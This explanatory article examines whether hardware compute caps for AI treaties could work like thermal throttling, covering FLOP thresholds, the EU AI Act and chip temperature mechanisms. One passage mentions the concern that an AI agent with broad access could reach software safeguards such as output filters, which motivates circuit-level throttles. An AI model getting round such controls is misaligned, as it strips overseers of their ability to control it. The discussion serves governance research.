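# Thermal Throttling as a Model for Hardware Limits on AI Compute

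## Compute caps and the comparison with thermal protection

A compute cap limits the total number of arithmetic operations that a chip, a cluster of chips or a training run may perform. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) include one. The most capable AI models require enormous computations on specialised chips, which, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that a government can count and withhold. Inspectors cannot enforce a cap by watching every machine, so some researchers want to build the limit into the chip.

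Processors already have an automatic limit based on temperature. Sensors on the chip measure its temperature, and when a reading reaches a set point, the chip lowers its speed (thermal throttling). At a higher temperature, it switches off (thermal shutdown). *ThermE* (2026), a study of language models running on small devices, describes the built-in mechanism as reactive and preset, slowing the chip in stages after it has used up most of its thermal headroom. Much of this happens below the operating system, and it happens regardless of what the user wants. Could a manufacturer build a chip that stops at a compute cap in the same way?

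### Speed and quantity

An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Its circuits keep time with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks at a regular rate. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulates Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. A faster clock generally needs a higher supply voltage, because the transistors have less time to switch. The power used in switching rises in proportion to the clock rate and to the square of the voltage, and almost all of it becomes heat, as Burns (2024) points out in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*. Lowering the clock rate and voltage together (frequency and voltage scaling) therefore cools a chip but also slows it.

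A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Two easily confused measures are based on it. FLOP/s is the speed of a chip or cluster in operations per second, and total FLOP is the number of operations in a job. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

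The total number of operations is speed multiplied by time. An accelerator that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in the number formats common in training, would need 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years, to perform 10^25 operations alone at full speed. Ten thousand of them would need 10^6 seconds, or less than twelve days. (Real training runs take longer because no cluster keeps every chip fully busy.) Each chip runs at the same speed in both cases, so its speed is very weak evidence of the size of the run it belongs to.

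Anyone who drafts a cap has to choose between these quantities or combine them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements, four of which give figures. All four would prohibit training runs above a set total, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of them would also limit computing speed, Miotti and colleagues to 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre to 10^20, and both set the ceiling for a training run at 10^27 FLOP. A cluster running at Aguirre's maximum speed would reach that ceiling in about four months. At Miotti and colleagues' maximum, it would take more than three years, which is longer than most developers would spend on one model, so their speed limit would keep most training runs below the ceiling.

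### Layers of control

Who can remove a limit depends largely on which layer of the computer enforces it. The top layer is the application, such as a training program. Below it, the operating system allocates the machine's resources, and a driver translates the operating system's requests into commands for a particular chip. The next layer down is firmware, which is software stored on a device to start and manage its hardware. The BIOS is the firmware that configures a computer's processor and board before the operating system starts. The bottom layer consists of fixed circuits, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture.

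The owner of a machine normally controls the application, the operating system and the driver, and can change many BIOS settings. The owner may not fully control the firmware, because a manufacturer can sign it cryptographically and build the chip to reject any version without a valid signature.

The phrase "hardware limit" obscures these differences. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define a hardware-enabled mechanism as one that serves a policy goal through functions embedded in the hardware, including network cards and switches as well as accelerators. But they add that some of these mechanisms may need only firmware or driver changes, with no new circuits. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes starting with firmware updates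 for exported chips. Later generations would add a hardened security module that blocks any chip without valid firmware or, where the rules require one, a current licence. A driver update and a dedicated circuit can both be called hardware governance, but removing them would take an owner very different amounts of work.

Ma and Forzani have another reason to put the limit in hardware, which is that they worry about the AI model itself as well as its owner. An AI agent with broad access to a computer can reach any safeguard that runs in the same software, such as an output filter or file permissions, so they want a throttle built into the circuits with no interface visible to software. Their threat model assumes that a human attacker has physical access to the chip but cannot alter its circuitry. That seems reasonable for an argument about AI agents, but it leaves out physical tampering with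 the circuitry, which is one of the hardest problems for a treaty.

### Training compute in law

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The evidence for this proxy comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training resources and model error. As developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model whose small versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. The article replies that all-or-nothing outcomes are often what matter, such as whether a car crashes.

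Compute is also convenient to regulate. A developer can estimate it before training begins, an inspector can in principle check it afterwards, and large training runs are so expensive that a high threshold leaves universities and small companies unaffected. But compute doesn't measure danger, and the article recommends a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

Training compute has known weaknesses as a proxy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, collects several from the literature. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A developer could also train a large "teacher" model above a threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model below the threshold for sale. Extra computation during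 inference, the running of a finished model, can also improve its answers without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that all existing threshold regimes attach obligations to training compute and none to inference.

The main compute threshold now in force is in the EU AI Act. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. Its provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP.

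Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *Beyond Training* reports that the threshold still applied in September 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

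In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations in total. It also covered computing clusters that had fast networking and a speed of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Neither instrument is a compute cap. A developer who crosses 10^25 FLOP in Europe takes on duties but may continue training. Both instruments also depend on developers' own figures. Ansari finds that neither jurisdiction has established an independent technical way to check whether a reported total is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed every run. Even careful, honest developers could report different totals for the same model, because there is no agreed standard for what to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model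 learns from its main body of data, while the EU's total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release.

### The status of the comparison

A chip that counted its own operations would help fill that gap, and thermal protection is a familiar example of a chip measuring something and acting on the result. But nobody appears to have proposed using thermal protection itself for this purpose. Ansari reviewed the literature on compute governance from 2022 to 2026 and, after merging overlapping ideas, identified 20 hardware-level mechanisms: seven for monitoring what people do with compute, six for verifying claims about it and seven for enforcement. They range from cloud providers' billing records and chip location tracking to on-chip operation counters, off-switches and export controls. Thermal limits are not among them, and heat comes up only as a way to detect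 undeclared data centres from a distance with infrared sensors.

The survey also rates how ready each mechanism is. Inspections and export controls are deployable now, while on-chip counters and off-switches still need research and development. These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Koopmanschap and Barten approached the question through treaties, and their eight proposals list much the same hardware controls: limits on bandwidth and latency, limits on FLOP rate and numerical precision, and kill switches. Their proposals do not include a temperature limit either.

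A few published ideas come close. Burns argues for a limit on how densely manufacturers pack transistors, partly because dense chips create so much heat, but the aim is to reduce energy use and open up the industry. Burns does not discuss thermal throttling or the size of training runs. O'Gara and colleagues include energy, in joules, in a list of quantities that a chip could meter. Energy is closely related to heat, but a meter adds up energy over time, whereas a thermometer shows only the current temperature. Ma and Forzani propose throttling AI chips in response to a command from a trusted authority or a detector of bad behaviour, rather than in response to temperature. They considered reducing the clock speed, which is how thermal throttling usually works, but set it aside as too coarse because it slows every kind of work on the chip.

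Thermal protection is only an analogy for a compute cap. It shows that a chip can limit itself without help from the operating system. Whether anything else carries over depends on features of the limit that are easy to confuse with one another.

### Four tests for a hardware limit

Four questions separate those features, and they apply equally to a temperature limit and to a mechanism that engineers design for governance:

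1. Does the limit measure the quantity that the rule regulates?
2. Can the operator of the chip change it?
3. Does it survive physical possession by an opponent?
4. Can an agreed authority set it and update it?

Compute is hard to measure, even with purpose-built designs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a scheme in which a chip halts when it has used up the compute allowance in its licence, a cryptographically signed permission. The meter counts clock cycles, which are easy to track and follow usage time closely. But the clock ticks just as fast when most of the arithmetic units are waiting for data, so the count only approximates FLOP.

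A limit can measure the right quantity and still be under the operator's control. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters that track FLOP, instructions and power use. Because Nvidia built them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces, Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against anyone who wants to cheat. They might be good enough with a cooperative cloud provider.

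The comparison with heat is most likely to mislead about the risks of physical possession. A chip's owner usually wants thermal protection to work because it prevents damage to the chip, whereas a compute cap works against the owner. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has largely been motivated by protecting users' privacy and confidentiality, and that governance turns those users into possible attackers. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. How much resistance a limit needs depends on who is trying to defeat it. A company that wants to save on licence fees will give up long before a government with a semiconductor laboratory does, and Ansari argues that against governments the realistic aim is to make tampering leave evidence for an inspector to find.

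A manufacturer can work out a chip's maximum safe temperature from its materials and design, without diplomatic negotiation. A compute threshold is a political choice that becomes outdated. Ansari cites estimates that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, which is one reason some analysts want to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a fixed number of operations train a more capable model each year. By the estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, they contribute the equivalent of another doubling of compute every nine months. A regulator might thus have good reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold in the same year. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold but contains no formula for doing so. A threshold fixed permanently in a chip's circuits could not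 be amended at all, and if it could be changed remotely, someone would have to decide who may change it.

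## How chips slow down and shut off when they overheat

Thermal throttling is a feedback loop, like the thermostat in a refrigerator. Once the chip has slowed down and cooled below its set point, it returns to its earlier speed. Under a heavy workload it soon heats up again, so the loop tends to hold the chip near the set point, at whatever speed its cooling can support.

### Why a slower clock produces less heat

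Switching uses power because, each time a point in the circuit changes from 0 to 1, the supply charges a tiny capacitor, formed by the transistors and wires at that point. By the time the point has returned to 0, all the energy drawn from the supply has become heat. Added up over the whole chip, this is the dynamic power:

*P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

Here *f* is the clock frequency, *V* is the supply voltage, and *C* is the total capacitance of the circuits. The activity factor, *α*, is the average share of that capacitance that the supply charges each clock cycle.

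The chip's design fixes *C*, and the program largely determines *α*. A chip multiplying large matrices, the main work of AI training, switches far more of its circuitry per tick than one waiting for data from memory, so two programs can run at the same clock rate and produce very different amounts of heat. The chip can adjust only the other two quantities, voltage and frequency, while it runs.

Suppose a chip lowers its frequency by 20% and its voltage by 10% while running the same program. Its dynamic (switching) power falls to about 65% of its earlier level (0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648). Lowering the frequency alone would have left it at 80%, so the rest of the saving comes from the lower voltage. Each operation also takes only 81% as much switching energy as before (0.648 ÷ 0.8 = 0.81), so a chip with a fixed heat budget gets more work done by running steadily at a low voltage than by alternating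 between high-voltage bursts and idling.

The formula leaves out leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are not switching. Leakage rises with temperature and varies between chips. Leakage power falls less than dynamic power when the clock slows, so total power usually drops by somewhat less than 35% in a case like this one.

How hot the chip gets also depends on its cooling. Once conditions have settled, its temperature is roughly

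*T*(chip) = *T*(air) + *R* × *P*

where *R* is the thermal resistance of the cooling system, in degrees per watt. Take a 700-watt accelerator with a resistance of 0.08 °C per watt, in air at 30 °C. It settles at 86 °C. If it makes the cut in the example above, and nearly all of its power is dynamic, it settles at about 66 °C. Neither change is immediate, because the metal of the heat sink takes time to warm up and cool down. A cold chip can run faster than its cooling could support for long, and a hot one needs time to recover.

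### Throttling in an Intel processor

Intel (2026) describes each stage of the loop in the May 2026 datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors. These are personal computer chips, but AI accelerators go through a similar sequence.

Intel puts several digital temperature sensors on each chip, in the processor cores, the graphics cores and other areas. Each sensor gives its reading as the number of degrees below the maximum operating temperature, which Intel calibrates at the factory. The reading reaches zero at that maximum and stays there if the chip gets hotter.

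When any sensor reaches the limit, a block that Intel calls the thermal control circuit lowers the frequency and voltage of the processor and graphics cores, and keeps lowering them while the chip stays at the limit. In earlier generations, the BIOS had to program the combinations of frequency and voltage that the processor would step down to. The Series 3 processor calculates these combinations itself, taking into account its temperature, its clock setting and the number of cores in deep sleep.

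A fast clock at too low a voltage causes errors, so the processor lowers the frequency before the voltage when slowing down and raises the voltage before the frequency when speeding back up. It stops executing instructions only briefly, while the frequency changes.

Operating systems routinely request a higher or lower speed as the workload changes. While the chip is too hot, the processor defers any request for a speed above the one it has calculated for itself, but it accepts requests for a lower speed. So software can slow a hot chip further, but cannot use this route to speed it up. The loop needs no driver, no extra hardware and no interrupt-handling software, and Intel describes the protection as always enabled. (Some software can still move the point at which throttling begins, which is a separate matter.)

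If the processor is still too hot at its lowest frequency and voltage, it switches its clocks off and on in a fixed rhythm, which is called clock modulation. In each 32-microsecond cycle, the clocks are on for 8 microseconds (25%) and off for 24. Intel sets this ratio at the factory, and it can't be changed afterwards. Programs continue to run in short bursts, because even a slow clock of 400 million ticks a second ticks 3,200 times in 8 microseconds.

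Clock modulation saves less power for the same loss of speed than the first stage does. The voltage is already at its minimum, so cutting the chip's remaining speed by three-quarters reduces its dynamic power by about three-quarters, and each operation uses as much energy as before. Modulation ends once the temperature has dropped and a short built-in delay has run out. The delay keeps the chip from switching rapidly in and out of modulation when its temperature is close to the limit.

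Intel's older processors had the same two techniques under separate names. Thermal Monitor 1 switched the clocks on and off without changing the voltage. Thermal Monitor 2 lowered the frequency and the voltage, which, by the formula above, gives the same cooling with less loss of performance. The current design combines them, using the more efficient technique first.

When lowering frequency and voltage doesn't cool a Series 3 chip quickly enough, the processor can also skip individual clock ticks. The nominal frequency stays the same, but the effective frequency can fall below the official minimum. Each performance core can throttle on its own, as can each group of four efficiency cores (smaller cores that use less power), so one hot core doesn't have to slow down the rest. Another feature uses a machine-learning algorithm to limit the temperature of the computer's outer surface. Intel designed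 it to work during start-up and when no thermal driver is present.

### Power limits and signals from the board

A processor can also slow down when it is not especially hot. Intel gives system designers several power limits. One applies to average power over a period, and others restrict short spikes above it. The processor can briefly exceed its sustained power rating while the heat sink can still absorb the extra heat, a feature Intel sells as Turbo Boost. When that allowance runs out, the clock rate falls, whatever the temperature. Someone looking only at the clock rate could easily mistake this for thermal throttling.

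Other components on the board can overheat too, including the voltage regulators that supply the processor, which the processor's own sensors do not measure. Intel therefore provides an electrical connection, FORCEPR#, through which a circuit on the board can slow the processor down. When the board activates this signal, the processor quickly drops to a low frequency and stays there until the signal ends. If the signal keeps coming back, the processor also lowers its maximum frequency until the interruptions stop, and later raises it again.

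On many earlier Intel processors, the equivalent connection was PROCHOT#, short for "processor hot", and it worked in both directions. According to an older Intel datasheet, the processor activated it when its own temperature was too high. The board could also activate it to make the processor slow down. On the Series 3 chips, FORCEPR# is only an input, although the datasheet is not entirely consistent. Its signal list gives the direction as input but describes the signal as an indication that the processor is hot, and a passage on voltage regulators calls it bidirectional. In either version, an external circuit can slow the processor without supplying a temperature reading, and the processor cannot check whether the regulator really is hot.

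In a well-designed computer with adequate cooling, Intel expects brief thermal events to reduce performance too little to measure. It warns that poor cooling can cause noticeable slowdowns and keep the processor at or above its maximum temperature for long periods, which shortens the chip's life.

### Thermal shutdown

If a fan stops or a heat sink comes loose, a chip may produce more heat than can escape, even at its lowest speed. Intel acknowledges that in extreme cases continuous throttling may not be enough to cool the chip. The processor therefore has a separate last stage, in which it shuts off even though this stops the running program.

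Before the final cut-off, if throttling is active and the temperature stays high, the processor records a critical-temperature status and can warn the operating system, which may have time to shut down in an orderly way. Intel does not guarantee that the processor will keep executing instructions between this warning and the cut-off. Intel's older datasheet set a more specific condition for the warning, which was that both Thermal Monitors had been active for more than 20 milliseconds without bringing the temperature down. Intel then recommended removing power within half a second to prevent permanent damage to the silicon.

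The final cut-off relies on an internal sensor that Intel sets to trip well above normal operating temperatures, to avoid false alarms. At about 125 °C, the Series 3 processor stops all execution and activates a signal called THERMTRIP#, according to Intel's signal list. WikiChip's *Thermal protection*, a reference page on PC processors, explains that the motherboard is then supposed to power off the processor, which can run again only after a reset. An earlier Intel datasheet gives much the same temperature and requires the board to shut off the core voltage within a specified time. It also notes that the signal works independently of what the processor is doing.

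The chip can stop its own calculations, but it depends on the board to remove the power. Intel lists three other trip points in the same system for the Series 3 internal sensors: cool, hot and catastrophic. Crossing the cool or hot point may generate an interrupt, which software can handle or ignore. Crossing the catastrophic point switches the system off unconditionally.

Shutdown is older than throttling. According to *Power and Thermal Management*, a chapter of Intel's developer manual, the P6 family of processors (which began with the Pentium Pro in 1995) introduced a single sensor that halted execution at a preset temperature until the next reset. The Pentium 4, Xeon and Pentium M then added a second sensor that triggered throttling at a lower temperature. Throttling keeps most machines from ever getting hot enough to shut down. This is much better for users, because throttling only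 slows the computer, whereas a shutdown destroys any work that exists only in memory.

### Types of slowdown in NVIDIA accelerators

Data-centre accelerators use the same ideas at much higher power. The H100 and H200 modules that NVIDIA sells for eight-GPU servers are rated at 700 watts each. NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, part of the documentation for its monitoring software, lists the reasons why a GPU may be running below its highest available clock rate. Those that involve heat or power differ mainly in how abruptly they act:

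| Type of slowdown | What triggers it | What happens to the clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Software thermal slowdown | The GPU or its memory reaches its maximum operating temperature | They fall far enough to keep both within their limits |
| Hardware thermal slowdown | The temperature is too high | They fall by a factor of two or more |
| External power brake | A signal from outside the GPU, for example from the server's power supply | They fall by a factor of two or more |
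| Software power cap | The GPU would otherwise exceed its power limit | They fall far enough to stay within the limit |

NVIDIA also has a broader category, hardware slowdown, which covers excessive temperature, the external power brake and a fast-acting protection against excessive power draw. The software may also report it during an ordinary clock change, so its appearance in a log does not prove that the GPU has overheated.

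The software thermal slowdown corresponds to the first stage of Intel's loop. The much cruder hardware slowdown halves the frequency, which halves the dynamic power even if the voltage stays the same. The temperature should therefore fall quickly, but the GPU also slows down. A healthy server should rarely need the hardware slowdown.

The external power brake, which resembles Intel's FORCEPR#, lets a server reduce the load immediately if a power supply fails, since the remaining supplies may not be able to power every GPU at full speed. The power cap works continuously and more gently. Under a power cap, the GPU's clock rate also depends on the program, because a program with a high activity factor reaches the limit at a lower frequency than one that spends much of its time waiting.

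NVIDIA's list also includes a slowdown caused by other GPUs. An operator can put several GPUs in a "sync boost" group, where all of them run at the highest clock rate that every member can reach. If one GPU in the group gets hot and slows down, the cool ones slow down too. NVIDIA advises checking the other GPUs in the system to find the cause of such a slowdown.

### Published temperature limits

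NVIDIA's *H100 PCIe GPU Product Brief* (2022) lists thermal limits for a plug-in card version of the H100, which differs from the 700-watt module in cooling and power. Like Intel's sensors, the card reports a margin, the number of degrees left before software slowdown begins. The margin is zero at the maximum operating temperature. Two degrees past that point, a hardware slowdown cuts the clock rate by 50%, and at five degrees past it, the card shuts down.

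Only five degrees separate the first gentle adjustment from power-off. If the software slowdown fails to hold the temperature, the hardware has just three degrees to prevent a shutdown, which helps explain why it makes such a deep cut. The brief also gives two absolute figures, called thermal qualification temperatures: 87 °C for the average of the GPU's internal sensors and 95 °C for its memory.

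Older NVIDIA software displayed limits as absolute temperatures. A question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp*, lists them for an unnamed GPU model, with a maximum operating temperature of 88 °C, slowdown at 92 °C and shutdown at 95 °C. These limits are slightly further apart than the H100 card's but follow the same order.

According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support article, last updated in May 2026, a fully loaded GPU in a server with four NVIDIA A100s may reach 85 °C and begin to throttle when the surrounding air is warmer than 28 °C. Dell recommends cooling the room.

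These two numbers give a rough estimate of how much a warm room slows the GPU. At full load the GPU is about 57 °C hotter than the air. In a room at 33 °C, it can be only 52 °C hotter before it reaches 85 °C, so its power has to fall by about 9%. If the voltage falls in step with the frequency, power varies with the cube of the frequency, so lowering the clock rate by 3% is enough. If the voltage cannot fall any further, the clock rate has to drop by the full 9%. The estimate ignores leakage and any change in fan speed, but it suggests that five extra degrees in the room would slow the GPU modestly and not bring it close to halting.

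### AMD's equivalents

AMD's Instinct accelerators are the main rival to NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. AMD's *GPU violations*, a guide to its monitoring software, uses "violation" to mean time that a GPU spends throttled because it has reached a limit. For the MI300 series and newer models, the software tracks five kinds separately. Three are for overheating in the processor package, its high-bandwidth memory and its voltage regulators. The fourth, package power tracking, covers power draw above the limit and is the counterpart of NVIDIA's power cap. The fifth, PROCHOT, which AMD describes as emergency throttling at a critical temperature, appears to be the closest match for NVIDIA's hardware thermal slowdown.

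According to AMD's guide, a temperature above 95 °C at the GPU's hottest point, combined with a high share of throttled time, is a sign of thermal throttling. The guide gives no general shutdown temperature, but the monitoring software can display a particular card's slowdown and shutdown limits.

The MI300's software reports power and thermal violations as percentages of a sampling period. A thermal figure of 50% means the GPU ran at reduced clocks for half the period. A GPU can reach both limits at the same time, so the two percentages may overlap. AMD suggests reading 1–25% as light throttling and anything over 50% as heavy throttling with a significant loss of performance. But the percentages do not show how far the clock rate fell. A GPU that ran 2% slow for the whole period would score 100%, while one that ran at half speed for a tenth of the period would score only 10% despite losing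 more work. The older MI100 and MI200 series report only whether the GPU is throttling at that moment and why.

### Throttling on phones and other small devices

Throttling is easiest to see on devices with little cooling. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports that every measured training run on an iPhone was throttled for most of its duration. After 45 minutes of heating, a training step took 1.41 times as long as on a cold phone, and all six phases of the step slowed by similar proportions. The paper attributes the plateau in step time to iOS, which seems to lower the clock frequency just enough to hold the chip at its temperature limit. Once training stopped, the phone recovered its speed within minutes.

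They also tested whether rest breaks would help. On an already hot phone, they alternated twenty-minute blocks of continuous training with blocks that included pauses of one second after every step, three seconds after every step, or two minutes after every ten minutes of training. The phone did not make up the time it lost in the pauses, probably because power rises with the square of voltage. A rested phone runs faster for a while, but at a higher voltage, so it does less work for each joule of heat the case can shed than a phone training continuously at the throttled speed.

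*ThermE*, the study of language models on small devices, tracked a chip through 150 minutes of continuous use. The first sustained cut came after about 22 minutes, when the chip had reached 98.56 °C and the GPU's clock rate fell by 6.7%. A minute and a half later, the CPU's clock rate fell by 3.5%, and further cuts followed in stages. The two processors share their cooling, and *ThermE* found that they heat up and cool down together, so a processor with little work can still be throttled because of heat from the other.

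### Throttling in data centres

Data centres spend heavily to avoid overheating, and the evidence from them is less clear. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (2026) used records from MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, to predict GPU power use. It counted sudden power drops of more than 15% as throttling events and found that they were more closely linked to sustained heavy use than to extreme temperatures. The GPUs in the data did not reach the 80–90 °C range in which the researchers expected thermal limits to apply.

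That finding is hard to interpret because a GPU's power can drop when it throttles, but also when a job finishes a demanding phase or waits for data. Power limits may also have caused some of the events. NVIDIA and AMD GPUs can now record why their clock rate fell, and those records would be better evidence.

Even GPUs of the same model differ in performance. In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) ran identical tests on every server in three clusters at a German university computing centre. Repeated measurements of a single component varied by no more than 1%, but nominally identical components differed by up to 5%. One known cause is small manufacturing variations between chips, which affect how much current they leak and how fast their clocks can run. Frequency scaling turns these variations into differences in speed. Temperature also matters, but the researchers found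 that its relationship to performance differed between air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers. A GPU that runs 3% slower than its neighbour is therefore not necessarily slower because of heat.

Go, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements of large-model training in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*. They trained language models with roughly 30 billion to 175 billion parameters on three clusters: 64 NVIDIA H100s, 32 H200s and 16 AMD MI250s. Each MI250 appears to software as two GPUs. They discarded the first ten training steps of each run so temperatures could settle, then recorded temperature, power and clock frequency.

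A GPU's position inside its server affected how hot it ran. In the H200 servers, fans blow air from front to back, so the rear GPUs receive air that the front ones have already warmed. The rear GPUs were up to 27% hotter in degrees Celsius, so if a front GPU were at 60 °C, a rear one could be at about 76 °C. They also throttled more, and the imbalance lasted throughout training, with no clear periods of cooling. The MI250s showed a smaller version of the same effect, with the two halves of a single package differing by 5–10 °C.

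Go and colleagues rate throttling on a scale from 0 for the least affected GPU in each configuration to 1 for the most affected. The scale clearly locates the problem at the rear of the server, but it doesn't measure how much speed the hot GPUs lost. A 1 could stand for a large cut in the clock rate in one configuration and a trivial cut in another.

Even a small cut in one GPU's clock rate can slow down a whole group, because GPUs that train a model together have to exchange results at every step. The fast ones wait for the slow ones, which engineers call stragglers. Suppose eight GPUs share a step equally and one slows down by 10%. The average clock rate falls by just over 1%, but if the others have to wait for the straggler, the whole group slows down by 10%.

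The amount of heat also depends on how developers divide the work. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs handles a different set of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs split the calculations within a layer, which requires much more communication. Go and colleagues found that deep pipelines generally kept the GPUs busier but produced higher peaks of power and temperature. Heavy use of tensor parallelism drew less power, partly because the GPUs spent so much time exchanging data.

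Two common ways of speeding up training made the heat worse. Letting a GPU calculate while it sends or receives data raised peak temperatures in every configuration, and in some pipeline-heavy runs the resulting throttling helped cancel or even reverse the benefit. Processing more training examples at a time, in larger batches, raised peak power and temperature on the NVIDIA clusters whether or not it sped up training. On the MI250s, larger batches generally helped, because the GPUs ran out of memory before they came under thermal stress.

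Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, lowered both power use and temperature. Inference used less power on average than training, although short bursts of intense calculation still produced high power peaks.

A power failure in a single node, not heat, caused the most severe slowdown that Go and colleagues describe. The node's GPUs became more than four times slower, and the disruption spread through the entire training pipeline.

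The researchers also tried to work around the uneven cooling. They grouped GPUs by temperature and gave the cooler groups the early pipeline stages, which tend to require more work. This improved training efficiency by up to 2%, though it increased power draw and made temperatures less even. They then moved some of the model's layers from the hotter groups to the cooler ones. With Meta's Llama 3 70B, the hotter groups handled 19 layers each and the cooler ones 21. Efficiency rose by 4% and the temperature gap shrank by 8%. With GPT-3 175B, the split was 11 to 13, a proportionally larger shift. The temperature gap shrank by 17%, but efficiency fell by 7%, presumably because the hotter GPUs had to wait for the cooler ones to finish their extra work.

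## Which thermal settings software can change

Thermal protection works without the operating system's help, but that does not put all of it beyond software's reach. The factory fixes some of its values permanently. The BIOS or other firmware sets others each time the machine starts, and the operating system or a driver can adjust a few while it runs. Intel and NVIDIA document these main ones:

| Setting | Who sets it | Can software change it later? |
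|---|---|---|
| Shutdown temperature, Intel processors | Intel, at the factory | No |
| Maximum operating temperature, Intel Core Series 3 | Intel, at the factory | No, but software can read it |
| Throttling on or off, older Intel processors | The BIOS, at every start | Yes, although Intel forbids it |
| Temperature at which throttling begins, Intel Core Series 3 | Intel, with an optional offset | Yes, but only downwards |
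| Power limits, Intel processors | Usually the BIOS | Yes, unless they are locked |
| Slowdown and shutdown temperatures, NVIDIA GPUs | NVIDIA | No, software can only read them |
| Target temperature and power cap, NVIDIA GPUs | NVIDIA sets the allowed range | Yes, within that range |

### Whether the BIOS can switch throttling off

According to WikiChip, the BIOS can disable the throttling circuit or change how it operates on x86 processors in general, which include most Intel and AMD chips for PCs and servers. Intel's May 2026 datasheet for the Core Series 3 describes the protection as always enabled, with a maximum temperature that users cannot configure. The two descriptions are compatible because WikiChip's undated entry covers decades of processors, while Intel's datasheet covers one recent family.

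According to Intel's developer manual, Pentium 4-era processors started with throttling disabled after every power-up or reset, and the BIOS had to turn it on. Intel also told programmers that operating systems and applications "must not disable" the mechanism, which implies that the hardware did not prevent them from doing so.

A processor would still run with throttling turned off. In an October 2009 datasheet for Pentium processors, Intel warns only that such a chip is operating out of specification, so Intel no longer guarantees its behaviour or lifespan.

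The same Pentium would shut itself down in a thermal emergency whether or not throttling was on. Intel's datasheet for the Core i7-900 series says that users cannot configure the shutdown temperature and software cannot read it. An older Intel design guide explains that the factory calibrates this temperature for each chip and nobody can change it afterwards. WikiChip's statement about the BIOS therefore applies to throttling on older chips, but not to thermal shutdown.

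Software could also slow the 2009 Pentium even when it was not hot. It could keep the clocks on for 12.5% to 87.5% of the time, in steps of 12.5 percentage points, while automatic throttling used a fixed 50%. The automatic setting took precedence if the chip was too hot, so a program that asked for 87.5% on an overheating chip would get 50%. Intel's developer manual treats software throttling as an addition to automatic throttling, not a replacement.

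On the Series 3, software can still move the point at which throttling begins. It supplies an offset in degrees, which the processor subtracts from the factory maximum:

*T*(throttle) = *T*(maximum) − offset

With a maximum of 100 °C and an offset of 10 °C, throttling begins at 90 °C. A laptop maker might want this to keep the case cooler. Intel provides the offset only for lowering the threshold, so a badly chosen value makes the computer slow but does not put the chip at risk. Intel recommends leaving the offset at zero for the best performance.

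Software can also make the lowered threshold less strict by having the processor compare it with an average temperature, weighted towards recent readings. The chip can then go above the threshold briefly instead of throttling as soon as it reaches it. An average above the threshold never triggers clock modulation, the harsher stage of throttling. Intel's datasheet describes two other programmable thresholds for detecting changes in temperature.

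Some doubt remains about other current chips. Intel says on a customer help page that the throttle temperature can vary with BIOS settings. This could mean that the BIOS can only lower it, but one datasheet does not show that every recent processor works this way. Even in the Series 3 datasheet, Intel in one place describes the throttling circuit as active "if enabled", probably wording left over from an earlier generation.

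### Motherboards that shipped with weaker limits

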